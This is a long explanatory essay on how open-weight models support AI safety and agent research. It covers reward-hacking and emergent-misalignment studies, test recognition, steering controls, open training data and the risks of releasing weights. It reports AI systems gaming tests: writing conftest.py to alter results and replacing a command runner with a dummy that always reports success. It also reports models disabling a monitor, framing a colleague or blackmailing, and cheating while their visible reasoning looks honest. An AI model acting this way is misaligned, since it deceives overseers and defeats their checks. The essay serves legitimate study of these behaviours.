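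Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), therefore rebuilt the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and models with 20 and 120 billion parameters from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family.

In one version, Golechha and colleagues first trained each model on about 70,000 invented documents, such as blog posts and research papers, that described three ways to cheat on coding tests. One was to create a file called conftest.py, which a common Python testing tool loads automatically and which can alter the test results. After some training in following instructions, the models attempted programming-contest problems in a sandbox where all three tricks worked. They also trained control models the same way, but with the tricks disabled.

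Both Olmo models learned to cheat, and neither GPT-OSS model did. Golechha and colleagues then gave the models Anthropic's six tests for misbehaviour, after correcting some faults in the grading. One test checks whether a model will frame a colleague. These are the rates of misbehaviour for the four Olmo runs, two for each size:

| Run | Framed a colleague | Average of all six tests | Average of the other five |
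|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 65% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 39% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 25% | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 15% | 5.7% | 3.8% |

The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how much the result depends on a single test. The two runs of the smaller model differed only in their random seeds, yet one framed a colleague far more often. The smaller model's control also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from cheating. The larger model's average was significantly higher than its control's.

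In another version, the prompt described the tricks and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat in most of these runs, but even the worst runs averaged only 4.0% to 6.4% on the six tests. Golechha and colleagues concluded that they had consistently reproduced the reward hacking but not the wider misalignment.

This kind of training often includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In a new result, the researchers found that with a high penalty, the larger Olmo model more often tried to solve the problem honestly in its visible reasoning and then cheated anyway. A monitor that read only the reasoning would miss such cases. The researchers could discover this only because they controlled the penalty, which users of a closed model can't do.

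An earlier step would also have been impossible with a closed agent. Golechha and colleagues added the invented documents to Olmo before it had been trained to act as an assistant, using copies its developers had published from that stage. OpenAI has released GPT-OSS only in its finished form, so the researchers had to add the documents after that training. The difference in timing might be why the GPT-OSS models didn't learn to cheat from the documents, but the experiment can't confirm it.

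### A harder set of tasks

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, used a wider variety of coding tasks, some from existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench. They trained the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B without any documents or prompts explaining how to cheat, and both models found ways to do it. In one environment that prevented the models from overwriting the tests, GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

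The trained models also tried to cheat much more often on several kinds of task they had not seen in training. In other unfamiliar settings, they tried one trick and gave up. However, both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests for misbehaviour before and after training. The only exception was Kimi, which sometimes disabled a monitor both before and after training.

Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke broader misbehaviour with a prompt that called reward hacking evil. The models cheated less for a while, then went back to cheating, and their behaviour otherwise barely changed. Fine-tuning on insecure code, a method from an earlier study, did make both models broadly misaligned, so they are capable of emergent misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov could not establish why reward hacking didn't produce it. The choice of model may still matter, since a model might respond differently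 to reinforcement learning than to fine-tuning on examples. Or the invented documents may have taught Anthropic's and AISI's models to associate cheating with a malicious character. Yudelson and Ivanov also concede that their training may have been too weak, and that nearly all their tasks involved software.

Yudelson and Ivanov could not have run this experiment on an ordinary closed agent either, because they had to do their own reinforcement learning for many steps, changing the mix of tasks as the models improved. Other researchers can now download the trained models, but the full code for the tasks is available only on request.

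Results on emergent misalignment differ among closed models too, so it would be premature to conclude that Claude's doesn't transfer to open models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a version of the closed model o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tests. It scored 0% on the paper's main test of misalignment, although it became more deceptive about its use of tools. That test differed from Anthropic's, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

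Open models also differ from one another. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS models trained on some exploits used new ones more often whether or not the prompt asked them to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when asked. Across these studies, how developers trained a model seems to matter more than whether they published its weights.

The remedies may not transfer either. Anthropic had found that "inoculation prompting", in which the prompt permits cheating during training, reduced the wider misbehaviour. A reader's comment on the study by Golechha and colleagues points out that a prompt asking the models to cheat produced the study's highest average rate of misalignment. The error bars are wide, so this result only justifies repeating the test.

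Emergent misalignment may also be less common than published results suggest. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post says that several earlier attempts to produce it by training models to cheat failed and were never published. Open tasks and models make such failures easier to check, but only if researchers report them.

### When models learn to recognise tests

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes safety testing before release less reliable. Heidari and colleagues followed how this ability develops in Olmo 3 by comparing its published checkpoints, which were saved after pretraining on general text, fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's preferences, and training in reasoning.

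Heidari and colleagues recalculated the direction in each model's activations that separates real use from tests at every stage of training. The pretrained model already distinguished the two. Fine-tuning on example answers sharpened that distinction and changed the direction, but later training hardly moved it. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) between the pretrained and later versions was only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one, compared with at least 0.998 between any two stages after pretraining.

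The larger model's written answers changed more gradually. Signs of test awareness appeared in 0.9% of them after pretraining, 3.4% after fine-tuning on examples, 3.8% after preference training and 6.1% after training in reasoning. Steering the model along the direction also had a stronger effect at each successive stage.

This study needed weights from earlier in training, and most open-weight releases include only the finished model. Only the developer can do the same work on a closed model, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Hua's summary of the results in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model recognised tests increasingly often during the later stages of its training, and internal features related to evaluation became active more often. The broad pattern therefore holds for at least one closed model that is much more capable than Olmo.

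Researchers have also found that both open and closed models can believe they are being tested without saying so. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, researchers placed open-weight models in scenarios that tempt an agent to do harm. Most of the models almost never mentioned being in a test, but that did not mean they were unaware of it. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a tool that translates Claude's activations into text. The company used it to find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test and didn't say so. Research on open models gave outsiders a reason to expect this in closed ones, though only Anthropic could confirm it for Claude.

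### Checking Anthropic's method on another model

Anthropic also steered Claude Opus 4.6 as part of its safety assessment. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one direction associated with tests made Claude mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Anthropic could treat the increase in misbehaviour as an estimate of how much worse Claude would behave if it didn't recognise the test, provided steering had no other effect on its behaviour.

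A team at AISI tried the method on the open-weight model GLM-5, using a scenario that gives an agent an opportunity to blackmail someone, according to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*. The article is AI-generated, so its details need some caution. The team calculated one direction from sentences about tests and real use, as Anthropic had. It calculated another from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, which should have had nothing to do with blackmail.

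The shelf direction affected blackmail about as much as the test direction did. GLM-5 usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf. When steered towards the top shelf, it said it was in an evaluation and did not blackmail anyone. At least in GLM-5, then, a direction's effect on behaviour is weak evidence that it represents what its name suggests.

Anthropic may still be right about Claude despite this result. The AISI team still thought that Anthropic's experiments were probably detecting real changes of behaviour in response to tests, and Claude might react less to irrelevant directions. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because they can't add the shelf direction to Claude's activations. But the work on the open model produced a specific control experiment that Anthropic can run and that readers of its reports can ask about.

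Open weights also let strangers check one another's work quickly. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes an experiment that steered a Qwen model towards the idea that a program, rather than a person, was grading it. The model behaved worse in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but very slightly better in one about blackmail. A reader commented on the post that they had repeated the experiment with separate code written by Claude and added a test to distinguish the effect of the evaluator from that of the grading criterion. With a closed model, the company would have had to grant the same access to both the original researchers and the reader.

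### What makes an agent succeed

Some research on open agents needs no access to their internals, so its findings are much easier to test on closed ones. Wiedmann and colleagues varied several conditions for agents working on scientific tasks, including how much information the agent received and how long it could run. They then repeated the experiment with a model from another open-weight family, Step-3.7-Flash, and with the closed model Claude Sonnet 5.

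Information affected the results most for both open families. The time budget ranked third for those families but first for Sonnet 5, while the other conditions stayed in the same order. A team that relied on the open models' results would have known roughly what affects Sonnet 5's results, but would have underestimated the value of giving it more time.

Sonnet 5 needed less than half as many tool calls as the largest Qwen model and made about a fifth as many errors in them, but it cost more and had a lower overall score. So researchers can't assume that the closed agent will do better on a given task without checking.

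*Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in a science gateway, a service that gives scientists access to shared software and computers. The models used "skills", written instructions for an agent, which the researchers had developed with a frontier model and then adapted. In repeated trials of three models, the best scored only 0.06 lower than Claude at building workflows. The other 18 ran each task only once, so their ranking is uncertain. The leading models failed where an instruction could be read in more than one way. Open agents may therefore be a cheap way to find ambiguous instructions, even when the final product will run on a closed agent.

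### The objection from external validity

Critics can question whether research on open agents has external validity, meaning that its findings hold outside the conditions of the original study. Open models are usually less capable than the models behind the closed agents most people use, their developers train them differently, and researchers run them without the filters and monitoring of a commercial product.

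The best open models are now fairly close to closed models in capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put them four to seven months behind in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that they had to attack without help. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the short tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the longer network attacks.

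Estimates of the general gap between open and closed models are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put it at four to eight months, and Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December was about three months.

A few months can still make a large difference. NIST tested models on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and GLM-5.2 completed 11, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. A researcher studying how agents behave late in a long attack couldn't learn much from an open agent that rarely gets that far. AISI also warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

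The models in safety studies are often much further behind than the best open ones, because researchers need models they can afford to train or examine. The largest model Heidari and colleagues used had 49 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. For these studies, the four-to-seven-month estimate is too low.

But more capability doesn't always change behaviour predictably. AISI found that every model in one set of cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend by capability, and concluded that the details of training had a large influence. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from 7.8% to 14.1% for five closed models, over 475 runs each. If closed models can differ this much, a single open model is a poor guide to how all of them behave.

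Open models also vary widely in how well they recognise tests. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports a study that measured how often models recognised a test and adjusted to it. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning. A study that used only DeepSeek would have underestimated the problem even for other open models.

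*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and found that the change in activations on the first few words of random text was enough to reveal that subject. An auditing tool that finds a hidden behaviour in a model trained specifically for an experiment may therefore be detecting these traces, and could miss the same behaviour in an agent that acquired it gradually in ordinary training.

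The missing safeguards matter when researchers are studying a whole product. But a filter that hides deception would make it harder to find out whether reinforcement learning makes a model deceptive.

Researchers can answer much of the objection by repeating an experiment on several open families and then on a closed model, as Wiedmann and colleagues did. But closed models make this harder. *From 8B to Frontier* extended a study of harmful behaviour in small agents to the leading models. One reader suspected that the GPT models had recognised the test, and noted that this was hard to check because OpenAI's API does not show their reasoning. When a closed model behaves well in such an experiment, researchers may therefore be unable to tell whether the finding failed to transfer or the model recognised the test.

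The closed models in the comparison also change over time. The blackmail scenario comes from earlier research in which several frontier models took harmful actions. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in preventing misbehaviour in the original scenarios. If an open model resorts to blackmail in a test today and Claude does not, the difference may come from how recently each developer trained against that scenario.

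### How much safety research needs the strongest models

A 2026 analysis of 521 papers and blog posts asked how often AI safety research depends on frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. The works came from annual reviews of the field and dated from 2019 to 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, scored each work from 1, for research that needed no AI model, to 4, for results that required a frontier model. It had enough evidence to score 477 of them:

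| Dependence on frontier models | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Needed no AI model | 59 | 12.4% |
| Weaker models were enough | 248 | 52.0% |
| Stronger models helped, but the main result also held without them | 157 | 32.9% |
| Needed a frontier model | 13 | 2.7% |

This counts against the claim that useful safety research is possible only with the most capable models, though the need for such models varies by subject. In interpretability, which studies models' internal workings, 86.5% of the works fell into the top two rows. In research on controlling and monitoring untrusted models, 8.9% needed a frontier model, the highest share of any subject. A method for supervising a dangerous agent is hard to test on a model too weak to get around it.

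The language model's scores are less reliable for distinguishing between the middle two rows. The analyst scored ten works by hand and agreed with the model on only five, and all five disagreements were between those two rows. The small share in the last row seems more reliable. When the analyst rewrote the instructions to favour a finding of dependence, the model put 5% of a sample of 100 in that row. But the analysis can't include unpublished work inside AI companies, where research that needs frontier models is most likely to happen.

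The analysis also recorded whether researchers used open or closed models, which is separate from how recent or capable the models were, since a closed model can be old and weak. Of 330 eligible works, 64.2% used both kinds, 25.8% used only open-weight models and 8.2% used only closed models through an API. Among 93 highly cited works, 72.0% used both kinds and 12.9% used only open-weight models.

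These figures don't show that adding a closed model makes a paper more influential. Readers may value results that hold for both kinds, but large laboratories can also afford to test more models and tend to attract more citations anyway. A paper can also count as mixed without testing its finding on a closed model, because researchers use closed models as tools. Golechha and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove programming problems that were too easy. Heidari and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the open models' answers showed awareness of being tested. When OpenAI retires GPT-5.4, other teams can still measure those open models' activations, but they will need a different model to judge the answers.

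## Releasing an agent's training data

An agent's weights don't tell researchers what it learned from. For that they need its training data.

A chatbot learns mostly from text. An agent also learns from attempts at tasks, so its training data has more parts. For an agent that learns to repair faults like the login bug, they would include:

- tasks, such as a broken project with a request to fix it
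- demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing such tasks
- traces of earlier runs, by the same agent or a stronger one
- reward code, the grader that scores attempts during training
- practice environments, the containers or virtual machines in which the agent makes its attempts

The training data also includes the general text on which the developer pretrained the model. Developers can publish any of these parts and withhold the rest.

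### Questions that need the data

If the login bug and its fix were in the training data, an agent that fixes the bug may only be reproducing a memorized fix. This leaking of test material into training is called contamination. Researchers can look for signs of it in an agent's behaviour, but they usually have to search the training data to confirm it.

*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at the University of Waterloo to build search agents entirely from public materials, and gives an example of why researchers need access to training data. In HyDE, a popular search technique, a language model writes an imaginary document that answers a query, and a search engine looks for real documents that resemble it. The model may understand what a relevant document looks like, or it may have memorised documents relevant to the test queries. Researchers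 can't tell which if the pretraining text is secret.

Training data can also help explain where a behaviour came from. Suppose an agent deletes tests that its code fails. It may have learned this from demonstrations, or from reward code that gave full marks when no tests ran. A researcher with the data can find such examples, remove them and retrain the agent. Retraining is necessary to test whether the examples caused the behaviour, because a suspicious example may have had no effect.

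Other questions are about how a model's performance changes when only its training data changes. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on two datasets and measured how well it ranked search results on seven benchmarks. It averaged 0.544 out of 1 after training on a mixture of seven sources and 0.470 after training on one of them alone. Repeated runs differed by only about 0.001, so chance doesn't explain the gap. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more varied sources, because the datasets also differed in size and in how carefully people and models had labelled them.

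### Lumos and its 56,000 annotations

Lumos, which Yin and colleagues built in 2023, is an early example of an agent with public training data. It is now mainly of historical interest because it is based on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are very weak by current standards.

They fine-tuned one copy of the model as a planning module, which breaks a task into subgoals, and another as a grounding module, which translates each subgoal into actions that an ordinary program can carry out. Given a photo and the question "The device in her hand is from which country?", the planning module first produces the subgoal of identifying the device's brand. The grounding module turns this into a call to an image-reading tool, which returns "Nintendo". The planning module then produces the next subgoal, finding Nintendo's country.

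In the version that works step by step, the planning module *P* and the grounding module *G* compute

*s*ₜ = *P*(*T*, *s*₁, *e*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ₋₁)

*A*ₜ = *G*(*T*, *I*, *s*₁, *A*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁, *A*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ)

where *T* is the task, *s*ₜ the current subgoal, *e* the results of earlier subgoals, *I* the list of available actions and *A*ₜ the actions for this subgoal. A cheaper version writes all the subgoals at once, before it has seen any results.

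To train the modules, Yin and colleagues needed thousands of tasks divided into subgoals and actions. GPT-4 could not produce these reliably by itself, since it got only about 20% of steps right on Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. So they had GPT-4 rewrite worked solutions from existing benchmarks in Lumos's format, guided by four or five examples. After removing malformed results, they had 55,382 annotations for planning and 55,499 for grounding.

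On Mind2Web, the smaller Lumos got 27.6% of steps right, compared with 22.6% for GPT-4. But Lumos had trained on Mind2Web's training tasks, so the comparison is between a specialized model and a general-purpose one. Readers can take this into account because Yin and colleagues disclosed which datasets they trained on.

The results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, need a different caution. Lumos passed its sub-questions to another model, and the score depended heavily on which one:

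| Agent | Model answering the sub-questions | Accuracy on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| ReWOO, an earlier design, with GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 42.4% |
| Lumos (7B) | Llama 2 (7B) | 37.3% |
| Lumos (7B) | GPT-3.5 | 45.9% |
| Lumos (7B) | GPT-4 | 56.8% |

Lumos outperformed the GPT-based agent only when it could call a GPT model itself. Yin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to make the comparison fair, and they listed a fully open replacement as future work.

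The experiments on Lumos's own design are more informative. A single module trained to do both jobs scored 39.6% on HotpotQA, while two separate modules scored 45.9%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task not in the training data, the larger Lumos earned an average reward of 50.3 when trained on all four task types, and between 43.8 and 47.3 when trained on only one.

### What GPT-4's help does to reproducibility

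So an agent meant to free researchers from closed models was itself trained on a closed model's output. How much this matters depends on what researchers want to reproduce.

Anyone can download the annotations and fine-tune Llama 2 again without access to GPT-4. Recreating the annotations is much harder. Yin and colleagues identify GPT-4 only by the dates August 13 and September 13, 2023. They date the version that read images to January 24, 2023, before OpenAI had released GPT-4, so they presumably meant 2024. Even with the right dates, outsiders would need OpenAI to make the same versions available.

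Changing the annotations is also difficult. Yin and colleagues changed GPT-4's instructions to produce smaller subgoals, each matching a single action, and the HotpotQA score fell from 45.9% to 44.3%. A researcher who wants to try a third format today would probably have to write the annotations with another model, and then couldn't easily tell whether a different score came from the format or the new model.

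Publishing the annotations therefore removed most of the practical dependence on GPT-4, but not for research on how to make such data.

### OpenCUA and the missing recordings

Two years later, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, collected demonstrations on a much larger scale for computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard. More than 600 people recorded themselves working on their own computers. Wang and colleagues released the resulting dataset, AgentNet, which has 22,625 tasks averaging 18.6 steps, along with their recording tool, code, benchmark and models.

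OpenCUA describes its project as fully open-source, but its 7- and 32-billion-parameter models were trained on 41,428 recordings, almost twice as many as were published. Moonshot had produced the recordings made on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and agreed to release only 5,000 of them. Outsiders would most like to have the Ubuntu recordings because OSWorld, the project's main benchmark, runs on Ubuntu, and models trained on Ubuntu recordings did better on it than models trained on Windows and macOS recordings.

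Moonshot's Kimi team also supplied general training data, which made up 60% of the 7-billion-parameter model's mixture. Wang and colleagues do not list this data among the materials they released. The base models were Qwen models, which have open weights but secret training data.

Closed models contributed a great deal to the training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning that accompanies each recorded step, including comments on the person's mistakes. A model trained on about 27,000 recordings with a simple recipe solved 4.4% of OSWorld's tasks, while one trained with the full recipe solved 18.5%. The full recipe included other improvements, but in a narrower experiment, the more detailed, self-correcting reasoning raised the score from 11.5% to 15.3%. To train the largest model, Wang and colleagues added 8,000 runs by an agent that used OpenAI's o3. The resulting model scored 45.0%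 on a corrected version of OSWorld, the best open result at the time, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4%.

### Three releases from October 2026

Three more recent projects address different gaps. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides environments and data for training computer-use agents. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba project, studies agents that combine clicking with writing programs. Greenhouse has so far produced a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance.

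| | CUA-Lite | OpenGCUA | Greenhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Over 30,000 desktop tasks with graders, about 82,000 successful runs, nine converted datasets, code and models | Harness code, prompts and traces from eight models | Training data, code, settings and model weights |
| Missing | The training data of its Qwen base model | A trained model and the data to train one | The rest of the agent |
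| Role of closed models | GPT-5.5 produced 32,810 of the runs, and GPT-4.1 judges some tasks | The traces include runs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | None during training, though language models had corrected labels in a dataset it uses |

CUA-Lite offers the best evidence on how much a closed teacher contributes. Its developers fine-tuned the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B on successful runs by another model, then tested it on 332 desktop tasks:

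| Source of the runs | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 22.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (open-weight) | 34.5% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 37.2% | 44.8% |

The open teacher's actions were almost as useful as GPT-5.5's. Most of GPT-5.5's advantage came from the one line of reasoning that the researchers had asked it to write at each step.

However, the training data may include failed runs that a grader accepted, because Zhou and colleagues did not fully audit the graders and a language model judges some of the tasks.

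A published environment can also be hard to modify. OSWorld comes as a disk image without the recipe for building it, so the CUA-Lite developers had to work out what the image contained and rebuild it as a container. Across thirteen models, scores on the two versions differed by an average of 2.7 points, and the rankings were nearly identical. The container needs about a sixth of the memory, which makes training on it cheaper.

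OpenGCUA's traces are useful for studying failures. In one task, the agent had to fill in 125 answers in a workbook. GPT-6 Astra found the questions by examining the workbook's contents and answered them all. Qwen3.8-Max wrote a program for fixed ranges of rows that covered only 85 questions, and it didn't check for others. Such traces could also become training data, and a trained model is the main addition planned for the next release.

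Greenhouse goes furthest in removing dependencies. Lin and colleagues pretrained their 3-billion-parameter reranker from scratch on 287 billion tokens of public text, which took about 1,600 GPU-hours. It averaged 0.641 on five sets of search queries, compared with 0.653 for GPT-6.1 Sol. But ranking documents is much easier than searching over many steps, and Lin and colleagues concede that building a competitive reranker doesn't prove they can build a competitive agent this way.

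### Open versus reproducible

Lin and colleagues distinguish openness from reproducibility. They call a model fully open if every dataset and computation that led to it is public, without proprietary dependencies. It is reproducible if someone who repeats those computations gets substantially the same results, even if the weights don't match exactly.

Openness and reproducibility can occur independently. If a company shares its data and code with a partner under a confidentiality agreement, the partner may reproduce the result, but the model is not open. A public training recipe may also fail to reproduce the result when someone tries it. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues started from a model that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had published with its code and data. They trusted Karpathy's account of how it was made and did not repeat the training, so they had not verified that this open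 model could be reproduced.

They don't decide whether a model can count as fully open if a closed model helped make its data. They suspect it matters whether the closed model's output is already saved in a dataset or training still requires access to the model. Lumos does fairly well by this test. CUA-Lite's reinforcement learning on web tasks does less well, because GPT-4.1's output determines whether each attempt earns a reward. Once OpenAI retires GPT-4.1, anyone repeating the training will need a different judge model, which could reward different behaviour.

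The public software for WebArena, a browser benchmark, specified a version of GPT-4 Turbo as a grader. OpenAI has since retired that version, so the CUA-Lite developers substituted GPT-4.1.

Greenhouse starts from public datasets, whose makers may have filtered them in undisclosed ways or used closed models to write or label them. A sceptic could therefore object that Greenhouse still requires outsiders to trust the people who made those datasets. Lin and colleagues reply that people can inspect and remove individual examples in a dataset, which they can't do with weights. This is a good reason to prefer public data, but people inspecting a dataset will find it much harder to notice missing examples than bad ones.

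### Is a description of the data enough?

The Open Source AI Definition lets developers keep their training data private if they describe it well enough for others to build an equivalent system. According to Hatta, the Open Source Initiative made this compromise because developers often can't legally redistribute this data. The data may contain personal information or copyrighted work. Some laws let developers copy works for text and data mining (analysing them by computer) but not share the copies.

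The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, objects that an equivalent dataset is not the original. Free-software advocates expect developers to supply a program in the "preferred form for modification", the form a programmer would choose for changing it. The Conservancy argues that a description of a model's training data doesn't meet this standard and doesn't let others reproduce the scientific process that created the system.

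Some members of Debian, a volunteer project that distributes free software, go further and treat training data as part of a model's source. On that view, Debian's guidelines would prevent it from distributing most models that meet the definition, because their training data isn't redistributable. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework defines three classes of openness, and only the highest requires the raw training data.

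OpenCUA supports part of each side's argument. About 18,800 of its recordings are missing, but Wang and colleagues describe how people made the recordings and put the total cost of the published dataset at about $32,000, or $1.41 per task. At that price, another team could collect the same number of new Ubuntu recordings for roughly $27,000. If the team also found a substitute for the Kimi team's data, it could probably train a similar agent, which is what the Open Source Initiative wanted a description of the data to make possible.

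But nobody could use the new recordings to find out whether the missing ones included a particular test task, or which of the missing ones taught the agent a bad habit. The critics are right about those questions, because a description is seldom enough to investigate the original, though it is often enough to build something similar. A developer that can't legally publish the data could still let outsiders search it, which would answer some questions about contamination without giving anyone a copy.

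### Contamination from the release itself

Wang and colleagues say they made sure none of their recordings overlapped with OSWorld's tasks. Outsiders can check this only for the published recordings.

Published data can also cause contamination. CUA-Lite includes 707 tasks that its developers made by changing the requests in 256 of OSWorld's test tasks while keeping the same files and starting state. A model trained on these tasks could become good at OSWorld without becoming good at using computers. The developers therefore offer them for debugging and advise against training on them, but they can't enforce this.

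For web tasks, the developers trained models on 494 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark and tested them on 128 others. For phone tasks, they trained on 37 tasks from another benchmark's test set and tested on 52 of the rest. The training and test tasks were separate in both experiments, but anyone who later tested these models on either full benchmark would be including tasks the models had trained on. Because the developers described the split, other researchers can avoid this mistake.

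*OpenGCUA* poses a similar problem, because its published traces include successful runs on a newer version of OSWorld.

### Personal information, copyright and poisoned data

Recordings of people using their own computers can easily capture private material. OpenCUA's tool records the screen, the keyboard and mouse, and a text description of the interface. Wang and colleagues required contributors to sign a consent form and let them review everything before uploading it. Team members then examined each task, and GPT-4o rated its sensitivity from "none" to "high". GPT-4o sometimes gave a high rating because a password field was visible, even though nobody had typed in it. The team rejected tasks that contained private information.

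These precautions have drawbacks. The automatic check sent detailed descriptions of people's sessions to OpenAI. People who worried about the risks could decline to take part, so the data may underrepresent how they use computers. A stricter process would exclude even more people and tasks, but a looser one might expose a contributor permanently, because nobody can recall a dataset that others have downloaded.

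Copyright is easier to manage when developers create the material themselves. CUA-Lite's developers generated 1,722 tasks for their version of OSWorld. Most of these use files made for the tasks or public files, such as photographs from Wikimedia Commons and books from Project Gutenberg. The developers also record the licence of each of the nine datasets they converted. Recordings of ordinary computer use are harder to clear for release, because a screenshot of a web page may include text and images from many owners.

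Attackers can also use public data to compromise a model. Hatta notes that researchers have documented training-data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that teach a model harmful behaviour, and that text collected from across the web is especially vulnerable. Lin and colleagues point out that a hidden trigger learned this way still works when an organisation runs the model on its own isolated computers. Retraining may remove the bad behaviour that testers found but leave the trigger in place.

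Publishing the data lets more people look for planted examples, but reusing it can spread them. CUA-Lite combines nine datasets into about 1.26 million samples and invites further contributions. Its converters discard samples with missing images or impossible coordinates, which would catch broken data but not a well-formed malicious example. Data can also be wrong without an attack. For example, Liu found the grader's actions in HAL's archived traces. Anyone who trains on public traces therefore needs to clean them first.

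### Distillation and the providers' terms

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. CUA-Lite's use of GPT-5.5 is a clear example, and OpenCUA's use of Claude's reasoning is a partial one. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

If a company is suspected of breaking these terms, outsiders can rarely tell how much its models gained from distillation. They could judge this much better if the company published its training data, but a company that had broken the terms would have a strong reason to withhold it.

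The terms also complicate open research. When a team publishes a closed agent's traces so that others can check its scores, people can also use those traces for distillation, and they may never have agreed to the provider's terms. To avoid this, researchers can use an open-weight teacher, but in CUA-Lite's desktop test that gave a score of 35.4%, compared with 44.8% using a closed teacher. Even then, they can't be sure that no closed model contributed to the teacher's training. The open teacher in that test was a Qwen model, whose training data is secret.

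## The risks of releasing model weights, and staged release

Published traces can reveal test answers, and published training data can expose the people who recorded it. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the model, including any ability it has to cause harm. In autumn 2026, most of the debate about this risk concerned GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai.

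The case for withholding weights goes roughly like this:

1. Some models have abilities that would help people do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems.
2. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards.
3. A developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded.
4. So developers should withhold the weights of any model whose abilities exceed some limit.

The first three steps hold up fairly well for GLM-5.3. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because a release can be irreversible and help some criminals while still doing more good than harm. The argument needs another premise, that release adds more harm than benefit, and most of the disagreement is about that premise.

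### What GLM-5.3 can do

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in controlled environments to find security flaws in software. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on September 29. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits without human help. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to make a program do something it shouldn't. According to Anthropic, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself was Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April and gave only to selected defenders.

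*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises results from two tests of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. On known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. Neither Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, nor Claude Opus 4.6 ever did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold.

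The first test is good evidence that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at this kind of work, since a difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily arise by chance. The evidence for a threshold is weaker, because if each model tried each of the 100 tasks once, two equally good models would differ by four successes to none about 12% of the time.

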